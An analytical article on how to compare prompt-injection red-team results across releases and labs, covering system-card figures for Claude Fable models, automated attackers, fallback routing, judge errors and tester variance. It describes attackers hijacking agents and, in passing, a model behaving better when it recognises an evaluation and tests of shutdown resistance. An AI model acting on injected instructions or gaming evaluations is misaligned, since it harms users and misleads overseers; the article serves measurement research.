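Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 gives results for that model and its predecessor, Fable 5, on five prompt injection tests. The first replays fixed attacks that Gray Swan collected from its contests. The next three use Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which trains on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models and then runs unchanged against new ones. The last tests agents that use a web browser by replaying attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7.

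| Test | Attempts per scenario | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's fixed attacks | 15 | 6.5% chance of at least one success | 1.0% chance |
| Coding, older Shade | 200 | 9.70% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 9.26%, 31 of 40 |
| Coding, newer Shade | 200 | 86.87% of attempts, 40 of 40 scenarios | 56.87%, 38 of 40 |
| Computer use, Shade | 200 | 2.50% of attempts, 6 of 14 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
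| Browser use | 10 | 6.04% of attempts, 18 of 110 scenarios | 2.64%, 10 of 110 |

Within each row, both models faced the same attacks or attacker, scenarios and attempt budget. Both used extended reasoning and ran without probes, which are filters that check for planted instructions in what a model reads. The card names a judge only for the browser test, where a program checks whether the injection succeeded.

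Apart from the model itself, the main change was how often it answered requests. Anthropic filters dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests to its Fable models. When a filter blocks a request, an earlier model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic left this "fallback" on during the tests because customers experience it too.

With the older Shade attacker, Opus 4.8 gave 99% of the valid answers in Fable 5's test and 95% in Fable 5.1's, so the second row of the table mostly compares Opus 4.8 with itself. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests directly, and none of those attacks succeeded.

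With the newer attacker, about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests fell back to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was among those requests. Attacks succeeded on 57% of all requests, so they must have succeeded on nearly nine-tenths of the ones Opus 4.8 answered. Anthropic attributes the 30-point gap between the two releases almost entirely to fallbacks. The drop in successful attacks is real for customers, who get whichever model answers, but it is poor evidence that training made Fable itself more robust.

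Counting only the requests Fable answered directly doesn't fully solve the problem, because the filters determine which requests those are. Gray Swan's fixed attacks show how much this can matter. Among runs that fell back to a stand-in model, attacks succeeded in 1.13% for Fable 5 but only 0.06% (one of 1,653) for Fable 5.1. The stand-in was mainly the same model in both cases, so the difference probably arose because it received different requests. Fable 5's filters sent 60% of all runs to the stand-in, while Fable 5.1's sent 23%, mostly in coding scenarios, where these attacks rarely worked on any model.

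The best evidence that the model itself improved comes from the computer-use test. Only 10% of Fable 5.1's requests in that test fell back to a stand-in, and successes dropped from Fable 5's roughly 70 in 2,800 attempts to two. The test had only 14 scenarios, but Fable 5's successes came from six of them, so a single unlucky scenario can't explain the whole difference. In the browser test, 16% of Fable 5.1's attempts fell back, and those produced 21 of its 29 successes. About 12% of attempts with a stand-in succeeded, compared with 0.9% of those without one.

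Chance matters less than routing in this comparison. Fable 5.1's 1.0% on the fixed attacks is the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, and it rests on five successes in 7,124 runs. If the runs were independent, the true figure could be between about 0.3% and 2.4%, still well below Fable 5's 6.5%. The runs share attacks and scenarios, so the real range is wider.

A reader can therefore infer that the service Anthropic sells as Fable 5.1 did at least as well as Fable 5 against all of these testers. How much of the gain comes from the model itself differs from row to row.

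### How Anthropic's tests changed after Claude Opus 4.5

That comparison is more reliable because Anthropic tested the old model again. Comparing figures from two different cards is much more likely to mislead, even though Gray Swan has supplied many of the attacks since late 2025.

The contents list of Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes both Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which is a fixed set of attacks on agents that use tools, and separate tests with adaptive attackers. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the benchmark's attacks succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100.

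The February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 gives results by type of task, number of attempts and whether safeguards were in place. VentureBeat reported that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

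In May, Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 with the Gray Swan benchmark, Shade and an internal browser test of 129 environments. It then began to replace the Gray Swan benchmark, and in June it based its claim that Sonnet 5 resisted injections better than Sonnet 4.6 partly on a new one. In the July card for Opus 5, Anthropic announced the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which draws on the later contests. In the September card for Fable 5.1, it expanded that benchmark by nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The expanded set has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. If those totals include the additions, more than a third of the attacks were new.

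Anthropic also stopped reporting results for models that had been targets in recent contests. This avoids the bias seen in the Gray Swan transfer test, where models faced attacks developed against them, but it removes some of the older models that a reader would want as a baseline.

Opus 5 appears in both cards, so its results show the effect of these revisions. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the July result, a 2.0% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model. Fable 5.1 cut the risk by almost four-fifths on the September benchmark, from 4.8% to 1.0%, but comparing its result with July's 2.0% would suggest that it only halved the risk.

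The coding results changed even more. Opus 5's July rate of 0.56%, quoted in the first section, rose to 2.68% in September with the older Shade attacker, and the number of broken scenarios from 13 to 27. Fallbacks are probably the main reason. The September tests were the first to include them, and Opus 4.8, as the fallback, gave 57% of the valid answers in Opus 5's test.

Figures from June support that explanation. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency's analysis of the Fable 5 card, gives attack success rates in coding of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The 0.41% matches the July figure for Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5, when tested with a filter against injections. If the 2.09% was also measured with that filter, it is close to the 2.42% that Fable 5 scored in September with probes on and Opus 4.8 answering nearly everything.

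The September card also corrects a mistake. Gray Swan had labelled some earlier runs of Claude 5 models "without thinking", but the models could reason in those runs because the default setting had changed. Readers who used the July card to judge whether reasoning helps against injections were therefore comparing two settings that both allowed reasoning.

### A stronger attacker and a different order

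For its September card, Anthropic ran both versions of Shade on the same 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan had trained the newer version for longer and on more varied attacks. The figures below show the share of attempts that succeeded with extended reasoning on and probes off.

| Target | Older Shade | Newer Shade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
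| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |

Opus 5 looks more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but much less robust against the newer one. The order also reverses with probes on. The older attacker's success rate was 0.39% on Opus 5 and 2.05% on Fable 5.1, while the newer attacker's was 18.21% and 12.80%. Which model is more robust therefore seems to depend on the attacker, but fallbacks complicate the comparison. Of the requests Fable 5.1 answered, 95% were passed to Opus 4.8 in the first test and about 64% in the second, so the two attackers faced different mixtures of models.

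Sonnet 5's results are easier to interpret because none of its requests fell back in the first test. Its attack success rate rose by a factor of about 65, even though the scenarios, budget and model were the same.

No single factor converts results from the old version of Shade into results from the new one. Success rates rose by a factor of 65 for Sonnet 5, 34 for Opus 5, nine for Fable 5 and six for Fable 5.1. The increases were more consistent for Gray Swan's fixed attacks. Between July and September, the success rate rose by a factor of 2.4 for Opus 5 and 2.3 for Fable 5, whose July rate The Decoder lists as 2.8%. But two closely related models are too few to trust that factor for a model from another company.

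### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Google and OpenAI publish different kinds of evidence about their new releases. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives internal safety results only as increases or decreases, and notes that they come from automated evaluations, not red teaming. A two-point improvement could be a fall from 4% to 2% or from 50% to 48%, so readers can't compare it with another developer's rate.

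OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests drawn from real use and human red teaming. Giving both models the same requests is a sound basis for comparison. But if OpenAI chose some requests because Sol or an earlier model had handled them badly, the successor would tend to look better even if it were no safer overall, because some of those failures happened by chance.

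Prompt-injection tests allow a closer comparison, because in each column below the same tester attacked both the older and the newer model. The Google figures come from the agent-swarm study described earlier, with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, because that study is more informative than Google's model card.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older and newer model | Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 4 Argon |
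| Tester | Gray Swan's fixed attacks, September set | Gray Swan's fixed attacks, July set | Google DeepMind's agent swarm |
| Same tester for both | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attempts per scenario | 15 | 15 | 150 |
| Judge's criterion | Whether the agent took a harmful action | Whether the agent took a harmful action | Whether the agent misused a chosen tool |
| Safeguards | Blocking filters on, probes off | Whatever the public service includes | External filters off |
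| Rate of at least one success | 6.5%, then 1.0% | 20.8%, then 20.0% | 66%, then 13% |

It is reasonable to compare models within a column. Fable 5.1 and Argon each resisted their tester better than the older model in the same column did, and Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. Comparing results across the last row isn't reasonable, because the attempt budgets, goals and safeguards all differ. The swarm also adapts to its target, while Gray Swan's benchmark replays old attacks.

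The best available comparison between laboratories comes from Gray Swan, an outside tester that used the same set of attacks on each laboratory's models. In July, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Claude Opus 5 and a 20.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without probes and the others as offered to the public, possibly with extra safeguards. If those safeguards were present, the comparison would understate Claude's lead.

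The tenfold gap on those attacks is too large to put down to luck, but it doesn't establish that Opus 5 is ten times as hard to attack in general. Gray Swan chose the attacks because they worked on many of the contest models, so the benchmark has fewer attacks that work only on one company's models. Developers may also differ in how much they have trained on similar attacks. On the September set, the gap between Opus 5 (4.8%) and its strongest rival, Gemini 3.7 Flash (9.2%), was about twofold, although most other rivals scored between 24% and 53%.

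TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports results from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. These results rank models in a different order, even within one family.

| Target | GPT-Red, share of indirect attacks that succeeded | Gray Swan, chance of success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
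| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Sol was the weakest of the three against GPT-Red and the strongest against Gray Swan's attacks. The columns measure different things, but allowing more attempts would not normally reverse the ranking. GPT-Red's environments and Gray Swan's scenarios may involve different kinds of work, or GPT-Red may have adjusted to Sol more than to the smaller models. The GPT-Red gaps are also small enough that a modest difference in the mix of attacks could explain them. Even so, a buyer choosing between Sol and Luna would pick a different model depending on which test they used.

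Comparing each company's own headline figure would be worse. From OpenAI's 3.77% for Sol and Anthropic's 56.87% for Fable 5.1, a reader would conclude that the Claude model is 15 times as vulnerable, but the Claude models did much better on Gray Swan's shared attacks. Anthropic would look worse because it published the result of a harder test. A June 2026 VentureBeat guide to how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta report prompt injection also warns against quick comparisons, and lists the differences in method that make them unreliable.

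### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct method in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. They published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so that the tests could run.

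OpenAI wrote that it was not aiming for an exact like-for-like comparison, because differences in access and each company's deep familiarity with its own models made a fair one difficult. Anthropic similarly warned that it was hard to design a test that was fair to both companies' models, because it knew the abilities and limits of its own best.

Familiarity can affect the result either way. Testers who know a model well know where it is likely to fail, which makes it look weaker. But a developer that has used a test for months has probably also trained its models to do well on it. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini. They did well on OpenAI's tests of whether a model keeps to its operator's instructions when a user tries to override them, so OpenAI's models did not have an advantage on every test.

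If the companies ran matching tests, an exchange like this could measure the home advantage. Suppose both had run jailbreak tests, and Claude was 10 points weaker than GPT on OpenAI's test, while GPT was 4 points weaker than Claude on Anthropic's. If each company's test favours its own model by the same amount, that amount is 7 points, the average of the two gaps, and Claude is really 3 points weaker. This calculation was not possible in 2025 because the companies tested different things. Anthropic concentrated on behaviour such as flattery, cooperation with misuse and resistance to being shut down.

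### Evaluators who return for the next release

A system card usually reports results from whoever tested that model, and different people may test the next one. Two arrangements from late 2026 could reduce this turnover. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

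Using the same people for every release would remove one source of tester variance, but they would learn from each round. Suppose a team succeeds in 12% of attempts against one release, and six months of practice would raise its rate against that release to 18%. If a new release then cuts the team's success rate by a third, the team would again succeed in 12% of attempts, and the report would show no progress even though the model had improved. As with automated attackers, the remedy is to test both releases in each round, with the human testers attacking them in a random order and the old release keeping its original safeguards.

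METR's work at both companies could also support a comparison between laboratories, but only if METR had equal access at each and attacked their models in the same way. OpenAI's assessors each work within a scope agreed with the company, and Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than METR. METR's staff may also be unable to use at one company what they learn inside the other.

Limits on publication can make results harder to compare even when they leave the main finding untouched. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. If a redaction removed the details of a safeguard or the number of attempts, nobody could compare the success rate with the next one. After a long delay, the older model could be unavailable by the time outsiders see the result and ask for a rerun.

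### Why developers keep changing the test

Developers have good reasons for changing their attacks. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, as Nasr and colleagues found with the twelve defences they tested. The older Shade attacker succeeded in only 0.3% of attempts against Sonnet 5, but the next version of Shade succeeded in 19%. Google DeepMind (2025) argues for automation because finding weaknesses by hand is slow and inefficient when models change so quickly.

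Developers can also train a model to pass a frozen test. Suppose a model fails against 20 of 100 fixed attacks, and its developer trains the next version to resist those and similar texts. The new version fails against two of the 100, but against 20 of 100 fresh attacks that are just as strong. The frozen test would show a tenfold improvement, even though new attacks would succeed as often as before. Anthropic says its models never saw the 110 browser environments during training, which guards against training directly on the test. It protects less well against a developer who studies the results and works on whatever failed.

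The newer version of Shade trains on the same 40 scenarios it attacks. It succeeded at least once in all 40 against Opus 5, with or without probes, so the count of broken scenarios can no longer show whether a later model is worse. Anthropic describes the set-up as deliberately permissive, because real attackers can't practise on the exact system they will face and risk detection with every try. The high success rates help measure differences between Claude models, but they don't predict how often customers' agents will be hijacked.

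The easiest way to keep some continuity is to run the old and new tests side by side for one release, as Anthropic did in September. Turning the fallback off in one set of runs would make this more useful, because readers could see the model's results separately from the service's. Anthropic plans to use the newer Shade as its main coding test. Its later results will be comparable with September's only if it keeps that version unchanged or tests Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 again.

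## What the cases share and when results can be compared

Whether a red-team exercise can rank models depends largely on whether the same testers attacked all of them. Others can check the ranking only if the organisers published enough about each tester. The main cases differ in both respects.

| Case | Testers | Same testers on every target? | Results per tester public? | What the design can compare |
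|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 324 crowdworkers | Random assignment, uneven numbers | Yes | Models, after a correction for general skill |
| Gray Swan, 2025 and 2026 | Almost 2,000 and 464 contestants | No, contestants chose | Leaders only, in 2025 | Models that are far apart |
| HackerOne and Hack The Box, 2025 | 217 active players | Mostly, though some skipped challenges | Partly | Difficulty of challenges |
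| Anthropic's classifier tests, 2024 to 2026 | Invited and public testers | No | Mainly for finishers | Whether anybody broke a system |
| STAR, 2024 | 225 attackers | One target | By demographic group | Treatment of groups, and judges |
| Scale AI, 2024 | A changing group of professionals | No | No | People and programs, roughly |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | Over 500 people and a search program | The program and three people | For those three people | Fixed and adaptive attacks |
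| Google DeepMind's swarm, 2026 | Four attacker models | Yes | Yes | Targets, one attacker at a time |
| University network, 2025 | Ten professionals and several programs | One target | Yes | Testers |
| Claude system card, September 2026 | Automated attackers | Yes | Yes | Releases, apart from fallbacks |

The two cases that compare models most cleanly both used programs as testers. Human testers mostly attacked a single target or chose their own targets, so the best evidence about differences between human testers comes from exercises that can't rank models.

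Wherever testers could choose how much to do, a few of them did most of the testing. About 50 people supplied roughly 80% of the attacks in Anthropic's 2022 data, and about 50 accounted for 88% of the activity in Gray Swan's 2026 contest. Large differences between models usually remained when the testers changed, but small ones often did not.

The cases differ on whether the choice of attacker or judge affects results more. In *CART* (2026), six language models took turns as the challenger, which writes and adapts the attacks, and as the judge. The average failure rate ranged from 12.7% with Gemini as challenger to 57.8% with GPT, but only from 17.3% to 28.5% across judges. The choice of challenger accounted for 73.9% of the variation and the choice of judge for 5.6%. But about three-quarters of the spread between challengers comes from GPT alone, so six other models might give a very different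 split. In STAR, by contrast, changing the judges had a clearer effect than changing the attackers.

### When two rates measure the same thing

Chouldechova and colleagues take their answer from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things without an agreed unit, such as democracy or intelligence. In a position paper for NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, they treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. Three things define that probability: which responses count as harmful (the success criteria), which harmful requests the attackers make (the distribution of goals), and the attackers' constraints, resources and information (the conditions).

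Two success rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two requirements. It must make sense to compare the underlying probabilities, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and each rate must measure its own probability accurately, which it calls measurement validity. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would lack conceptual coherence, however many patients it enrolled.

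The paper's main example is the first section's comparison between the best of 392 responses and a single response, both from a Llama 2 model. The single response was obtained with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds a string of characters to a harmful request and adjusts the string over 500 steps. The other method, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged but samples eight responses at each of 49 settings, and a scoring program picks the most promising one.

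GCG's rate estimates how often a single answer is harmful, while Generation Exploitation's roughly estimates how often at least one of 392 answers is harmful. An attack with a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer on each try has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 tries, so it can appear more effective than GCG, which worked 31% of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment with 49 answers at every setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 rose with temperature. Both can happen because the same average can come from different patterns of success across requests. If two requests in ten always work and eight never do, both rates are 20%. If all ten work a fifth of the time, the single-answer rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is nearly 100%.

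Repeating a request can work about as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from another study, sampled 50 answers to each unaltered request, and got at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had reached 88% on the same model, and most were below 60%. The two studies did not use identical judges, so the five-point gap means little, but a new method should at least beat repetition with the same number of tries.

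Allowing many attempts can also hide differences between models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a replay of attacks from the 2025 Gray Swan contest. With a single query, the attacks succeeded in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten queries, the success rate was close to 100% for most models. A buyer who saw only the ten-query results would have little reason to choose one of these models over another.

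Even within one contest, the same successes can produce very different rates. In the 2026 injection contest, participants could try an attack, look at the reply and then decide whether to submit it for judging. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants submitted only a quarter of their chats. Attacks succeeded in 3.2% of chats but 12.8% of submissions. The published rates are per chat, so they count every unsubmitted chat as a failure.

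Conditions also differed between models in that contest. The organisers switched off extended reasoning for most of them, so that models without it would not be at a disadvantage, but left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 was therefore measured with extended reasoning on for the first and off for the second. It may still be a fair guide for a customer who would use the two models with those settings.

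Testers can be scored by the same success criterion even if they were working toward different ones. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, a winning entry had to make the agent complete both the attacker's task and the user's original one, while the researchers' search program had to achieve only the attacker's task. The paper's main comparison rightly counts only the attacker's task for both, but the contestants were still aiming at a harder goal.

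A test's goals can also fail to represent what they are meant to. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier study had classed as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that complying would clearly break the rules in one case, arguably in seven and not in two. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and treated them as evidence of weak safeguards. Many of those successes may have been answers to acceptable requests.

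The paper's definition of the conditions does not mention who the testers are, but a fairly direct inference from the framework is that the conditions should name the population the testers come from. A paid crowdworker's chance of success and an experienced jailbreaker's are different probabilities, just as two-year and three-year survival are. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) similarly argues that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on the procedure for drawing out harmful behaviour, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling. Changing any of these can change the rate while the model stays the same.

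Reports of automated tests need to specify how the attack was set up as well as its name. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B in several versions that a careful researcher might have chosen. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on details such as how the program formatted the conversation and how precisely the model stored its numbers. Two laboratories could therefore run GCG against the same model and report success rates 14 points apart. Leaving out the system message, the text that normally sets up a conversation, lowered the rate to 47%.

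Comparable results sometimes require different procedures. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of toxic speech in Canada, where English and French versions of a system need different tests to measure the same thing. A red team for the French version would need French speakers, so the two panels could hardly be identical. The aim would then be panels of equal skill in their own languages, which is harder to verify.

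### Equally safe systems with different scores

A judge's mistakes can create a gap even when the testers, goals and conditions all match. In symbols, the judge-error formula from the first section is

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

As before, α is the true success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it counts as successes.

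Chouldechova and colleagues describe two equally safe systems, each with a true rate of 0.50. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet its expected score is 0.46 for the first system and 0.60 for the second. These figures imply that the judge's false positive and false negative rates differ between the two systems.

| | TPR | FPR | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 |
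| Second system | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 |

The judge is stricter with the first system's answers, so it misses more real successes but raises fewer false alarms. Its overall accuracy is the same for both systems, so a judge's overall accuracy is little help in comparing models. More attempts wouldn't remove the 14-point gap.

In practice, a judge's error rate can vary with the target model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares a judge's verdicts with human labels separately for each target model. On answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge missed 21 of 85 real successes and wrongly counted 4 of 87 failures as successes. It made the second kind of error on 2 of 100 failures from GPT-5.5 and none of 100 from Claude Opus 4.7. The sample contained no real successes for GPT-5.5 or Opus, so it can't be used to estimate how many the judge would miss on those models.

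With Gemini as the judge, its error rates would make a true success rate of 50% appear as about 40%, and a true rate of 1% as about 5%. The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below about 16% and too low when it is above that. A developer who cut the true rate from 50% to 1% would therefore measure a smaller drop than the real one.

If the error rates are known for each model, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

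α = (observed ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the two invented systems, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50. The correction also magnifies chance variation, here by a factor of 1 / 0.60, or about 1.7. It requires human labels for a sample of answers from every model, and preferably for every type of attack, because some attacks confuse judges more than others. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately by model and attack method, which they say jailbreaking studies rarely do.

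### How much a change of testers adds to the uncertainty

Once the judge is sound, the remaining question is how far a gap between two models could come from the choice of testers. The random-intercept model in Anthropic's 2022 study allowed for testers' general skill. A fuller answer divides the variation in results into three parts:

- *T* is the variance between testers in general skill, averaged over models.
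- *MT* is the variance from the tester-by-model interaction, or how far testers depart from their own average against particular models. (*MT* is a single quantity here, not *M* times *T*.)
- *e* is the noise in a single attempt, which varies even when the tester and model are the same.

Researchers in education and psychology have long used this kind of split to plan tests. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies it to automated evaluations, with test items, prompt wordings and repeated runs as the sources of variation. Averaging over more items, wordings or runs reduces the variance from that source. The same arithmetic applies if we adapt the method by replacing prompt wordings with testers.

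Suppose *n* testers each make *r* attempts on each of two models. If the same people attack both, their general skill raises or lowers both results equally and cancels out of the difference. What remains is

variance of the difference = 2*MT*/*n* + 2*e*/(*nr*).

If a separate panel of *n* testers attacks each model, skill does not cancel, and

variance of the difference = 2(*T* + *MT*)/*n* + 2*e*/(*nr*).

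This example uses invented values for 10 testers who make 50 attempts per model. *T* is 0.01, which means that testers' success rates typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points. *MT* is 0.0025, a typical departure of 5 points, and *e* is 0.16, the variance of a single attempt with a 20% chance of success.

| | Variance of the difference | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
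| Same testers for both models | 0.0005 + 0.00064 | 3.4 points | ±6.6 |
| A separate panel for each model | 0.0025 + 0.00064 | 5.6 points | ±11.0 |
| Differences between testers ignored | 0.00064 | 2.5 points | ±5.0 |

Suppose the two models' success rates differ by 6 points. An analyst who treats the 1,000 attempts as independent would call the gap statistically significant, because it exceeds the 5-point margin. If the same people tested both models, the gap is no longer significant, and if separate panels tested them, the change of people alone could easily produce it. With only ten testers, an exact calculation would widen the first two margins.

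If the same ten people attacked both models, the margin of 5 points shows whether those ten did better against one of them. But a claim about testers in general has to include *MT*, because another ten people would have different strengths.

Extra attempts per tester don't help much when the testers are the main source of uncertainty. If each tester made 500 attempts per model instead of 50, the standard error with separate panels would fall only from 5.6 to 5.1 points. Panels of 20 people making 25 attempts each would lower it to 4.3 points without increasing the total number of attempts. A developer with a fixed budget should usually hire more people for less time each, unless the task needs many hours of practice before anyone succeeds.

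These formulas also assume that everyone makes the same number of attempts. When they don't, the effective number of testers is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares of the attempts. Fifty of the 324 crowdworkers in 2022 did 80% of the work, so the group was equivalent to at most 77 equal contributors. The 464 contestants in 2026 were equivalent to at most 64.

The hardest quantity to estimate is *MT*, as a result in *RedTWIZ* (2025) shows. The paper describes one team's entry in a tournament between attackers and defenders. One of the team's attack methods succeeded in 66.7% of 48 attempts against one defender and in 8.3% of 12 attempts against another. Most of this difference came from the defenders rather than from a particular strength of the method, since the team's attacks as a whole succeeded about 66% of the time against the first defender and 15.5% against the second. The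 8.3% is also a single success, and one more would have raised the rate to 16.7%, slightly above the team's average against that defender.

An estimate made with one kind of tester may not hold for another. In the simulated exercise by Feffer and colleagues, a stronger attacker model raised success rates against every target and increased the unexplained variation between sets of instructions about tenfold, but the broad effects of wording stayed the same. A laboratory that measured *T* and *MT* with one attacker model would need to measure them again after switching to a stronger one.

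Goals are another source of uncertainty, which the three-part split leaves out. Beyer and colleagues note that jailbreaking datasets typically have 100 to 500 requests and that some studies use as few as 40. With 75 successes on 150 requests, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, without allowing for differences between testers. Giving both models the same requests reduces this uncertainty, for the same reason that using the same testers does.

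### Designs that make comparisons fairer

In the example above, the most effective remedy is a crossed design, in which every tester attacks both models. Thirteen testers would then be enough to make a 6-point gap significant, while separate panels would need 34 testers per model, or 68 in total. The advantage is smaller when testers differ mainly in which model they attack more successfully. If *T* were 0.0025 and *MT* were 0.01, the standard error would be 5.1 points with the same testers and 5.6 with separate panels.

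When the same testers attack both models, they carry working attacks from the first to the second, which makes the second look weaker. Having half the testers start with each model spreads this effect equally across both, but the later attacks still aren't independent of the earlier ones.

When there are too many models and goals for every tester to attempt them all, each can take a share. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5-Mini and a version called GPT-5-Mini-R, with and without a monitor on its output. Each of 127 remote workers received ten combinations of a system and one of 19 task types, and most combinations went to 17 people.

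| System | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Share of tasks broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | 265 | 52 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R with monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% |

The fall from 36.2% to 11.7% is about seven times its ordinary standard error, so differences between testers are unlikely to explain it. The testers also worked harder on the system they broke less often. The monitor's further effect, from 11.7% to 7.1%, could be due to chance even if all the testers were equally skilled. If each task in the table is one person's attack on one combination, the total is 804, well below the 1,270 expected from ten assignments per tester. The three systems have similar totals, which suggests the missing work was not concentrated on one of them, though the people who dropped out could still have differed in skill.

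If separate panels are unavoidable, testers should at least be assigned to them at random, though two small panels can still differ by chance. The 5.6-point standard error in the illustration already assumes random assignment. When people choose their own targets, as in the Gray Swan contests, the error could be larger, and the formula can't be used to estimate by how much.

Results from panels with no members in common can be compared if both panels also test the same reference model. Suppose one panel succeeds in 12% of attempts on last year's model and 20% on the reference. A new panel succeeds in 9% of attempts on this year's model and 30% on the reference, so it is evidently the stronger panel. The raw success rate fell only from 12% to 9%, but it halved as a share of the reference rate, from 60% to 30%. This comparison assumes that a stronger panel's success rate rises in the same proportion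 on every model.

With the earlier values, but with differences measured in percentage points instead of ratios, adding 50 attempts per tester on a reference model would lower the standard error from 5.6 to 4.8 points. If testers instead split their existing 50 attempts between the new model and the reference, the standard error would rise to 6.0 points. A reference therefore helps only if testers have time for extra attempts, or if the panels differ by more than random selection would produce.

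Repeated contests are well suited to using a fixed reference model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists six rounds of Gray Swan's injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. If every round included the same open-weight model, which its developer could not withdraw or quietly alter, the results on that model would help show whether the pool of contestants was getting stronger. Contestants would also accumulate attacks that suit that model, so the organisers would need to replace it occasionally and include both the old and new reference models for one round.

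Testing a reference model can also show how much evidence a clean result provides. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends using a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability, to measure how often a procedure finds it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model has the ability, and the procedure never gives false alarms. A clean result lowers that probability to 17% if the procedure finds the ability in 80% of models that have it, but only to 44% if it finds the ability in 20% of them. The calculation overstates the evidence from a clean result if the new model recognises that it is being evaluated and behaves better than the reference model did.

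Publishing results for each tester takes little work and lets outsiders check whether a gap depends on a few people. An anonymous ID and the number of attempts and successes on each model would be enough for most purposes. Anthropic did this in 2022, but most later exercises have not.

Anyone with such data can resample by tester. The analyst draws testers at random, with replacement, until the new panel is as large as the original, keeps all the attempts by each tester drawn, and recalculates the gap between models. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps gives a margin of error that accounts for differences between testers.

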